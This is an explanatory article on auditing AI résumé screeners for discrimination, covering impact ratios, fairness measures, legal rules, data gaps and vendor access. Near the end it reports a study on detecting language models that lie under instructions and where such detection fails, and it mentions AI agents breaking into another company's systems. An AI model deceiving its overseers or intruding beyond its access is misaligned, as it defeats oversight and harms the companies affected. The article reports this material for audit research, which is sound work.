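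Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and 14 combinations of the two, comparing each group with the one that has the highest rate in its set takes 20 comparisons. If the tool treated everyone alike and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is different, but a false alarm is still likely.

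The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the six racial comparisons in the city's larger example, the threshold becomes 0.0083. The p-value for the gap between Black and white applicants is 0.0087, so the gap is narrowly no longer significant. That difference of 0.0004 is too small to justify changing one's mind about a screener. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also makes real gaps easier to miss.

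It is better to choose the main comparisons before looking at the results, for example women against men and Black against white applicants at the top-100 cut-off. The auditor can then also report the other comparisons and check whether any surprising gap recurs in the next hiring round.

### Pooling employers and jobs

An employer with few applicants can combine several years of records. The Uniform Guidelines also allow evidence from other employers that used the same procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. But pooling data across employers can hide a gap between groups that exists at each one.

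| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 224 of 800 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 252 of 1,000 (25.2%) | 1.05 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men at both employers but at a slightly higher rate in total, because most women applied to employer B, which selects a larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. It can also happen across jobs at a single employer, and combining jobs can create a gap in the total even when no job has one.

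The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing men and women within each job at each employer and then combining those comparisons. The Mantel–Haenszel method is a standard way to do this. The employers should also be using the same version of the tool in the same way, because the ratio at a company that interviews half its applicants is a poor guide to the ratio at a company that interviews 5%.

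### The applicant pool and the stage

The pool of applicants also affects the ratio. Suppose the employer's rates for men and women are both 30%, with 90 of 300 women selected for interviews. The employer then advertises to women who have never worked in customer service. Another 200 apply, and 20 of them get interviews. The women's rate falls to 110 of 500, or 22%, and the ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.73, even though 20 more women got interviews. The Guidelines allow for this by telling agencies to consider whether special recruiting has made the pool unusual. An employer should also get no credit for improving its ratio by discouraging women who were unlikely to get interviews.

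Gaps can also build up from stage to stage. Suppose women's selection rate is 0.90 times men's at the screener, again when the recruiter reads the résumés, and again at the interview. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

Under the Guidelines, agencies normally examine the whole hiring process first and look at its parts only if the overall result shows adverse impact. But the overall result can look fair even when a screener unfairly rejects women, if the recruiter later compensates by choosing more of the women who remain. The women rejected by the screener are still harmed. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence to a claim about one discriminatory stage. An assessment should therefore give the ratio for each stage as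 well as for the whole process.

Galdón-Clavell audited a Barcelona employment agency using records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. The difference was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less even when broken down by type of vacancy.

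| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77 compared with men of the same age. People over 55 were missing from the data, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio can't reveal this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. The audit found the gap by comparing the pool with official labour statistics. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether older people never registered, whether searches excluded them, or whether someone had removed them when cleaning the data.

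The result also depended on the date of the audit. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Rates for both sexes roughly halved over that period, which would have narrowed the gap even if the ratio of women's rate to men's had stayed the same. But that ratio also rose, from about 0.7 to about 0.87, based on the rounded figures.

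These results are a good reason to examine the parts of a process, but they don't identify the cause. The agency had no usable data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records didn't give a gender. The same person can also appear in many pairings, so a test that treats each pairing as a separate person will make the results look more certain than they are. The ratios are therefore more informative than the very small p-values.

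Galdón-Clavell writes that an audit like New York City's would have found no discrimination in the Barcelona case, because it would have looked only at aggregate results. This is a little unfair to the city, whose rule requires a ratio for the stage at which the tool acts. Nobody could have calculated that ratio in Barcelona, because the agency kept no record of whom the platform left out.

### Error rates and calibration

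Impact ratios don't account for whether a tool's predictions were correct, but two other measures do. A tool has *equal error rates* if, in every group, it rejects the same share of the people who would have done the job well and recommends the same share of those who wouldn't have. A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score do equally well in the job, whatever their group. For a tool that gives only a yes-or-no recommendation, the closest equivalent is that the people it recommends succeed equally often in every group.

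A screener generally can't have both of these properties, though both sound fair, if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning the share of people who would do the job well. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in group A would do well, compared with 20 of the 100 in group B. The table shows one set of results for group A and two possible sets for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, calibrated |
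|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Recommended | 50 | 32 | 15 |
| Recommended people who do well | 40 (80%) | 16 (50%) | 12 (80%) |
| Good applicants rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Weak applicants recommended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Impact ratio against group A | – | 0.64 | 0.30 |

When error rates are equal, only half of the people recommended in group B do well, so a recommendation is a weaker sign of success in group B than in group A. Good applicants in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to be turned away when a recommendation predicts success equally well for both groups.

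The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let b be the base rate, v the share of recommended people who do well, m the share of good applicants whom the tool misses, and f the share of weak applicants whom it recommends. Then, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017,

f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. For group B, b / (1 − b) is 0.25, so keeping v at 80% and m at 20% gives an f of 5%. The error rates therefore can't all match unless the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Even a perfect tool would recommend 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.40.

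The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data.

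A more basic difficulty is that employers lack some of the data they need. An employer can calculate an impact ratio from its own records and, with enough hires, check calibration among the people it hired. But it can't find the share of good applicants it missed without something like the random sample of low-ranked résumés described earlier. The base rates are uncertain too. If supervisors underrate people from group B, the figure of 20 in 100 partly reflects their bias.

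### A legal and moral choice

Choosing a measure means deciding who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes. The calibrated version in the table lets the employer trust a recommendation equally for either group, but it disadvantages good applicants in group B. Equal error rates protect those applicants, but half of the people recommended from group B then struggle in the job, which is bad for them and may reinforce a supervisor's prejudice. Someone who thinks the base rates result from unequal schooling or unpaid care may object to both versions and want the selection rates to be closer.

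Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, sex, religion or national origin. An employer that wanted equal error rates therefore couldn't simply lower the pass mark for one group, and would probably need a better predictor for everyone. Disparate-impact law starts from a difference in selection rates.

The federal government now disputes even that starting point. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because liability for unequal results encourages decisions based on race. The department made the same argument against Colorado's 2024 act. In the office's view, nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and courts should penalise only practices that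 suggest likely intentional discrimination.

The objection that nearly every requirement affects some group differently has some merit, since 20 comparisons are likely to turn up a gap somewhere. But it is a better argument against treating the 0.80 threshold as conclusive than against measuring the gap. Even the Office of Legal Counsel would use disparate impact as evidence of hidden intent. It would also make plaintiffs prove which practice caused the disparity, which would make measurements of each stage more useful.

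In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. This is a strong reason to look at outcomes, because a plaintiff will rarely find evidence of motive in a trained model.

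The opinion guides federal agencies and does not change the statute. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. In its agenda, the EEOC projected that it would rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Anyone who cites the four-fifths rule in an assessment should therefore check whether the federal text is still in force.

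New York City's formulas don't depend on the Guidelines, but its race and sex categories come from a federal workforce report called the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report. If the agency goes ahead, the city will probably want to write its own list of categories.

### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Colorado has tried to settle some of these questions in advance for insurance. A 2021 statute, Senate Bill 21-169, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data (which might include credit history or purchases) and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. According to JD Supra, the state's governance regulation for life insurers requires testing for such discrimination but leaves the method to a separate rule.

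A 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance would have life insurers estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, a method that introduces its own errors. An insurer would have to do further testing on approvals only if the difference in approval rates between groups was statistically significant and at least five percentage points (Troutman Pepper, 2023). The draft also required a significance test on premiums per $1,000 of cover.

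Requiring both significance and a minimum size is sensible. If the three invented employers were insurers and the same two steps applied to men and women, the one with 700 applicants would have to go further, because its gap is significant and seven points wide. The one with 70 would stop at the first step because its gap isn't significant, and the one with 70,000 would stop at the second because its gap is too small. The four-fifths rule alone would flag the ones with 70 and 700 applicants, even though the result for the one with 70 could easily be luck.

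But a threshold set as a fixed gap in percentage points works badly when few people succeed. The résumé screener sends only 5% of applicants to the recruiter. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the gap reaches five points only when the rates are 7.5% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.33. A five-point threshold makes more sense when an insurer approves most applicants.

In comments on a Colorado testing draft, the American Academy of Actuaries warned that p-values tend to shrink in very large samples and may be unreliable in small ones. The five-point threshold addresses the first problem but not the second, because a small insurer with a large gap could stop after the first step without learning whether the gap was real. The draft could have told such insurers to combine several years of data and test again.

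Colorado has not adopted the test. Some life insurers didn't know what to put in the testing section of their 2024 reports, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* waived that section for 2024 and 2025. An amended version extends the waiver to life, private car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Insurers' other duties under the regulation remain, so a life insurer must still provide for testing in its governance programme, but it can choose the method and needn't describe it in the annual report.

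Lenders have worked without a single prescribed method for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that regulated lenders almost universally expected to test their models for discrimination, but their methods varied widely. Lenders can therefore fit the test to the product, but two lenders with the same disparity can report different results. A common method like Colorado's would make results easier to compare, though a badly chosen threshold would hide the same gaps at every company.

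## Getting the data and access that a test needs

An employer that wants to test its résumé screener already has the applications, the scores and the names of the people it interviewed. It probably doesn't know every applicant's sex or race, and it almost certainly can't see the vendor's training data or the inside of the model. How much these gaps matter depends on the claim the employer wants to make.

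| Claim | What a tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-month employment gap costs ten points | The ability to submit résumés and see scores | The employer, through its ordinary account |
| Women and men get interviews at similar rates | Decision records and each applicant's sex | The employer, with gaps |
| High scorers do the job well | Scores matched to later performance | The employer, for people it hired |
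| The model didn't learn from biased past hiring | Training data, or a detailed description of it | The vendor |
| The score in the log came from this résumé and this version | Version logs and perhaps the model's internal calculations | The vendor |

Submitting résumés and reading the scores requires only *black-box access*, which lets the tester send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, the tester can also examine the model's internal calculations and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. *Grey-box access* is anything in between.

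Some tests also need a lot of computing power. Changing ten features one at a time on 2,000 résumés takes 20,000 extra scores, which would cost $1,000 at five cents each. Trying every combination of the ten changes would take 1,024 versions of each résumé and cost about $100,000.

### What vendors must hand over

Section 7153 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations requires a business that supplies ADMT to another business for significant decisions to provide "all facts available to the business that are necessary" for the customer's own risk assessment. The customer can complete its assessment without any test results, so a vendor can argue that they aren't necessary. The employer has a better argument if the vendor already knows about a problem, because the assessment must identify negative impacts and their causes, and a finding that the gap penalty lowers women's scores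 is a fact about both.

The vendor doesn't have to go looking for such facts. The California Privacy Protection Agency added the word "available" to make clear that the duty excludes information the vendor doesn't have. It also deleted another disclosure duty to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

The section covers only ADMT trained on personal information, so it doesn't cover a screener that applies hand-written rules, even if one of those rules is the gap penalty. The vendor also has no duty to an employer under this section if a trained recruiter there reads every résumé and makes the decisions, because the screener then isn't ADMT in California.

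Colorado's list is more specific. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's act requires a vendor to give each deployer:

- a general statement of the product's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of training data, as far as the vendor knows them
- known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the employer needs for its notices to applicants

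The vendor must also announce material updates within a reasonable time, so the employer knows when an old test may no longer apply. But a vendor that has never tested its product will have few "known" limitations to report. The act doesn't require the vendor to disclose test results, share the training data itself or let anyone test the model.

The duty applies only if the vendor marketed, configured or sold the product for consequential decisions. If the screener runs on another company's language model, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules would make the screener's vendor seek the model maker's documentation and pass it on. But a company that sells a general-purpose model may not count as a developer under the act, and would then have no such documentation to provide.

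The draft also came close to calling for a test. Under it, a vendor's monitoring instructions "should" include methods for collecting and analysing aggregate data, as appropriate. An employer could use those instructions to compare its selection rates across groups, if it knew each applicant's group.

### Applicants who don't answer

Employers usually let applicants decline to give their sex or race, and many applicants do. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a vacancy and 400 don't disclose their sex.

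| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 90 of 300 (30%) | 81 of 300 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Did not disclose | 70 of 200 (35%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.43 |
| Everyone | 160 of 500 (32%) | 111 of 500 (22.2%) | 0.69 |

The auditor can calculate only the 0.90. A significance test on the 600 people who disclosed wouldn't reveal the problem, because it tests whether chance could explain the result among those 600, not whether they resemble the other 400.

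The auditor does know that the employer selected 100 of the 400, and can use this to calculate the range of possible full ratios. If all 100 were men and all 300 rejected people were women, the ratio would be 0.28. If the sexes were reversed, it would be 3.0. This range is too wide to be much use, but assuming how many of the 400 are women narrows it. If half are women, the ratio is below 0.80 whenever at least 61 of the 100 selected people are men. The auditor can then ask whether 61 is plausible, which is easier to discuss than an unexplained "unknown" column.

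Filling the gaps from interview records can give the wrong ratio, because the recruiter has met only the people who got through. In this case, it would add 70 men and 30 women to the data, all of them successful, and leave out the 300 who failed. The men's rate would become 160 of 370 and the women's 111 of 330, for an incorrect ratio of 0.78.

A follow-up survey is better. Someone outside the recruitment team could write to 80 of the 400, chosen at random from both selected and rejected applicants, explain that recruiters won't see the answers, and ask again. Some will still refuse, but even 50 replies would show whether the two sexes had very different results. The employer should also check why the data are missing. Missing answers are probably less worrying if an old version of the application form had no question about sex than if women who expected discrimination chose not to reply.

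### Guessing race from names and addresses

An analyst who has no data on race can estimate it. The usual American method, *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on neighbourhoods. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, has used it to look for discrimination in car loans. For each race, the analyst calculates

weight = share of people with the surname × share of the neighbourhood ÷ share of the country

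and then divides each weight by the total of all the weights.

Suppose 55% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is 20% white and 75% Black, and the country is 60% white and 12% Black. The weight for white is 0.55 × 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 0.18. The weight for Black is 0.40 × 0.75 ÷ 0.12, or 2.5. The other races together add about 0.01. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.5 ÷ 2.69, or 93%, although most people with that surname are white.

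Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the address often determines the result. The method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. It also does poorly for Native Americans and people of mixed race, and can go wrong when someone changes their surname after marrying. It assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true.

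These errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger. In a hypothetical pool of 500 Black and 500 white applicants, 400 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white ones come from Northside, and the rest come from Southside. The screener selects 25% of applicants from Northside and 50% from Southside, whatever their race. The true selection rates are 30% for Black applicants and 45% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

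| How the analyst labels applicants | "Black" rate | "White" rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 30% | 45% | 0.67 |
| With 100 random errors in each group | 33% | 42% | 0.79 |
| By neighbourhood, with 100 errors in each group | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |

Random errors mix the groups and shrink the gap. Labelling by neighbourhood inflates it, because the Black applicants the analyst mislabels are those from Southside, who did well. Both methods mislabel 200 people, so the analyst can't tell from an overall accuracy of 80% whether the ratio is too high or too low.

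Analysts can reduce the problem by using the probabilities as weights instead of giving everyone a single label. Each applicant from Northside would count as 80% Black and 20% white, and each from Southside as the reverse. The weighted ratio here is 0.67, which is exactly right because race makes no difference within a neighbourhood.

If the screener treats Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood differently, the weighted ratio does not reflect that difference. Suppose it selects 20% of Black and 45% of white applicants in Northside, and 30% and 55% in Southside. The overall selection rate in each neighbourhood is the same as before, so the weighted ratio is still 0.67, but the true ratio is 0.42. The method can therefore miss much of the most important kind of discrimination, different treatment of people who are otherwise alike. An employer that relies on inferred race should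 ask a random sample of applicants for their actual race and publish the comparison.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Another approach is to ignore protected characteristics at first and look for any group of people whom the system treats unusually. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on a system that had already caused a scandal. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used simple rules to score more than 350,000 students and choose whom to check for improper claims. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher risk scores. The rules did not use ethnicity, but they singled out students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

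The researchers used records of about 299,000 students from 2014 and 2019. The measure of bias they chose was whether the rules called a student high-risk. Their software starts with all the students in one cluster. It finds the cluster in which this measure varies most, splits it into two groups of similar students, and repeats this a set number of times.

A search for the worst-treated cluster will always find one, even in random data, so the software forms the clusters on one part of the data, tests them on another, and corrects for multiple comparisons.

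The cluster with the most high-risk labels contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Separate totals from the national statistics office showed that this profile matched that of the students with a non-European migration background whom the rules had harmed.

This is encouraging, but the software mostly rediscovered the rules, which anyone at the agency could have read. The link to migration background came from the statistics office. Clustering should be more useful for a screener whose rules nobody knows. It might show that applicants with part-time jobs and long gaps in employment get very low scores. A person could then guess that many of them are mothers, and check. It could miss discrimination against disabled applicants if nothing else in their résumés sets them apart.

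### How much access is enough

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far extra data or computing power can replace access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, as auditors. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's *hidden layers*, the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

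| | Fairness gaps | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
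| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness audit used yes-or-no classifiers trained on invented data. Each took five inputs, including the person's group. The researchers pushed some classifiers towards equal treatment and others away from it, so that the gaps between the groups varied widely. The probes had to estimate the difference between the two groups' average predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained them on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others.

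For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

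The study's design partly explains its finding about computing power. A real auditor could subtract one average from the other in a spreadsheet, without training a network. The auditor in the study also knew the group for every query, so missing data wasn't a problem.

The second audit looked for a developer that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input that had the opposite answer and about the same confidence. With the screener, an auditor would submit a résumé that the model rejects, and the vendor would return the "interview" answer that the model gave to a very similar résumé.

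The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked an altered answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

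Access to the model's layers matters because different résumés can produce the same "yes". The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the résumé that later layers have lost. A cheating developer would also have to fake many layers consistently, which is harder than changing one answer. But even with these gains, the average across all the set-ups, some of which had very little data, was only about 0.69, so access alone doesn't make detection reliable.

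In the third audit, the researchers tested whether they could detect a language model lying. They used existing conversations in which four models judged statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Using the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probes scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. With no hidden layers, they scored 0.90 even with 3,000 conversations.

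The probes were much worse at recognising new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was a model changing its answer because the situation suggested possible harm, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data usually made results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to the lies in their training data.

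These systems were all either simulated or *open-weight* (anyone can download the model's parameters), because the researchers had to know the right answers and control every level of access. Goyal and colleagues also say that three tasks can't represent every audit. But the difference between the fairness and manipulation results has a simple explanation that should apply more widely. An employer negotiating over a bias test should usually ask for more decision records before asking for access to the model's internals.

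### Checking that the evidence is genuine

A vendor can mislead an auditor with real records by choosing which ones to send. Suppose the screener selected 300 of the 1,000 men and 210 of the 1,000 women in its full log, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. If the vendor sends a sample it calls representative, with 60 of 200 men and 58 of 200 women selected, the ratio in that sample is 0.97.

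The auditor should choose the sample. The employer can supply a list of every application number, taken from its own email or payroll software and not from the vendor, and the auditor can draw numbers from it at random. If the vendor can't find some of the applications drawn, the auditor should report how many.

The vendor might also run a cleaner version of the screener for the audit. To check, the employer can resubmit résumés whose scores it saved before anyone mentioned an audit, and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the audit version scores 5% of résumés differently, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since the vendor may have updated the software, and some language models give slightly different answers each time. The version log should help explain a mismatch.

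Submitting some test résumés through an ordinary customer account also helps, because the vendor has no reason to treat them specially. None of these checks requires white-box access. They would catch many crude forms of cheating, but not a vendor that recognises the test résumés and alters only the results for those résumés.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Vendors have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people with only black-box access can work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper copy. That data may include thousands of strangers' résumés. Crenshaw adds that disclosing scores could help fraudsters. That risk is a better reason to withhold fraud scores from the public than to withhold résumé scores from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

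Colorado's act protects trade secrets, but a vendor that withholds information must tell the employer. Under the August draft, the vendor would also have to name the legal basis and provide a substitute that meets the act's requirements without revealing the secret. For example, the vendor might say that the model penalises employment gaps without giving the formula.

Vendors can often protect applicants' privacy by providing totals instead of individual records. Counts of men and women selected for each job are enough to calculate impact ratios. If even the totals could identify someone, the vendor can add a little random noise to them, a technique called *differential privacy*. Changing 69 selected women out of 300 to 71 would move the ratio in an earlier example from 0.77 to 0.79, but a change of two in a group of four would make the ratio meaningless. With only totals, the auditor can't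 find errors in individual records or examine a group that the vendor didn't count.

Anonymised individual records can give misleading audit results. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. Common ways of reducing and anonymising individual records greatly increased the errors, even though the auditor only had to estimate differences between groups, one of the simplest audit tasks. *Synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the real ones, may also leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. A vendor that offers such data should first show that they give about the same impact ratios as the original records.

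The auditor can instead work on the vendor's premises, using the real data on the vendor's computers and taking away only the results. This resolves most of the confidentiality objection, but the terms of access can still ruin the audit. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven agreed questions, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Some AI companies now give outside evaluators longer-term access.

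An employer should settle the terms for testing a résumé screener before buying it. The contract could allow an outside auditor, include 20,000 free test scores a year, require notice before each update, and keep the old version available for six months. It should let the auditor report what the vendor refused to provide. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get all this, but it could ask jointly with the vendor's other customers, who need much the same tests.

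## Acting on the results

An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.77 should first check that the figure is right. In the earlier example, 120 of 400 men and 69 of 300 women got interviews. Suppose 30 of those women had withdrawn before the screener ran, and the application software logged them as rejections. The women's rate is then 69 of 270, or 26%, and the ratio is 0.85. Errors like this can also hide a gap, so the employer should check a reassuring ratio too.

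The employer then needs to find the cause of the disparity, which it can do by rescoring the same applicants with one thing changed at a time. If removing the ten-point penalty for employment gaps raises the ratio from 0.77 to 0.90, the penalty accounts for more than half of the disparity. If the ratio barely moves, the cause is something else, perhaps how the screener weighs experience.

### Whether the practice is necessary

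An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice is *job-related*. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) define a job-related practice as one that has "a demonstrable relationship to successful performance of the job" and measures a person's fitness for that specific job. Landlords and mortgage lenders can defend such a practice if it is necessary to a core interest, such as getting repaid, and actually serves that interest.

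To check whether the penalty for employment gaps is justified, the employer should compare people who had the same score before the penalty. Simply comparing hires with gaps to hires without them can mislead. Suppose supervisors rate 70% of last year's hires in each group as good. The penalty looks pointless, but the people with gaps were hired despite losing ten points, so their résumés must have been stronger in other ways. If gaps were irrelevant and the rest of the score predicted performance, these people should have done slightly better than their colleagues.

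If the penalty doesn't predict performance, the employer can drop it. If it does, the employer still has to consider a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller group disparity. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that in a federal employment case, the applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists and that the employer could have found it without undue hardship. An employer that has already looked for alternatives can respond to that claim much more easily.

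### Searching for an alternative

Nobody has settled what "about as well" means. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that some courts have wanted an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have also accepted that an alternative may have some administrative costs. The employer should write down how much worse an alternative can perform and still be acceptable before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a number that lets it keep its current model.

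The vendor will usually have to run the search, since it has the training data. Suppose it has 28,000 old applications for call-centre jobs.

1. It uses 12,000 applications to train candidate models, compares the candidates on another 8,000, and locks away the last 8,000. These last applications are the *held-out data*, which play no part in training or choosing.
2. It varies the features. One candidate ignores employment gaps, and another replaces them with months of customer-facing work.
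3. It varies the training target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. A model trained on recruiters' past choices will copy their habits, so the vendor also tries supervisors' ratings and the share of calls that solved the customer's problem.
4. It varies the threshold, always using the same one for everybody. Opening 200 résumés instead of 100 costs the recruiter a little over three hours and may bring in people whom the model ranks just below the line.
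5. It discards candidates that miss the agreed accuracy, picks the one with the smallest disparity among the rest, and tests that one against the current model on the held-out data.

The table shows an invented result for 4,000 men and 4,000 women. Each model recommends its top 5%, and call-centre managers who can't see the scores judge whether those people look suitable.

| | Current model | Alternative |
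|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 227 (5.7%) | 213 (5.3%) |
| Women recommended | 173 (4.3%) | 187 (4.7%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Recommended people judged suitable | 320 of 400 (80%) | 317 of 400 (79%) |

The alternative loses three suitable people in 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the ratio might be too, but the vendor can check by comparing the people who appear on only one list. Suppose the lists share 340 names, and women make up 20 of the 60 people only on the current model's list and 34 of the 60 only on the alternative's. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time, so the alternative probably is better for women. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the employer should switch, provided that the new model doesn't widen the gaps by race or age.

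### What a search can't show

The locked-away data matter because a search can select a model that scored well by chance. If ten models all had a true ratio of 0.76, the highest measured ratio on 8,000 applications would be about 0.88 by chance alone. This assumes independent errors. Models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. If a vendor reports the chosen model's ratio on the same data it used to choose that model, the reported improvement may not exist.

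Published experiments have had mixed results. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), some search methods found models whose lower disparity held up on new data, but another produced no statistically significant reduction there. A method that reliably reduced disparity could also become more likely to pass over the model that later proved the least discriminatory. The paper therefore cautions against punishing firms for having considered and rejected a model that looks better in hindsight. This seems right, because otherwise the employer with the best records of its search would be the easiest to sue.

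A search also has to stop somewhere. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a developer may stop when

b × E ≤ c

where c is the cost of training one more model, E is the further reduction in disparity that the developer expects from it, and b is the value of each unit of reduction. Suppose another model costs $300 and should narrow the gap between men and women by 0.1 percentage points. A developer that values a whole point at $2,000 expects a benefit of $200 and stops. One that values it at $5,000 expects $500 and carries on. The formula makes the decision explicit, but it has the same weakness as Hand's: the company chooses b, and a low enough b justifies stopping after the first model.

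Even a search that satisfies the formula can't prove that no better model exists, because it covers only the kinds of model that the developer tried. A plaintiff's expert may later find a better one by using a different feature or training target. The assessment should say "we trained 400 models of these kinds, and none within one point of the current accuracy had a ratio above 0.88".

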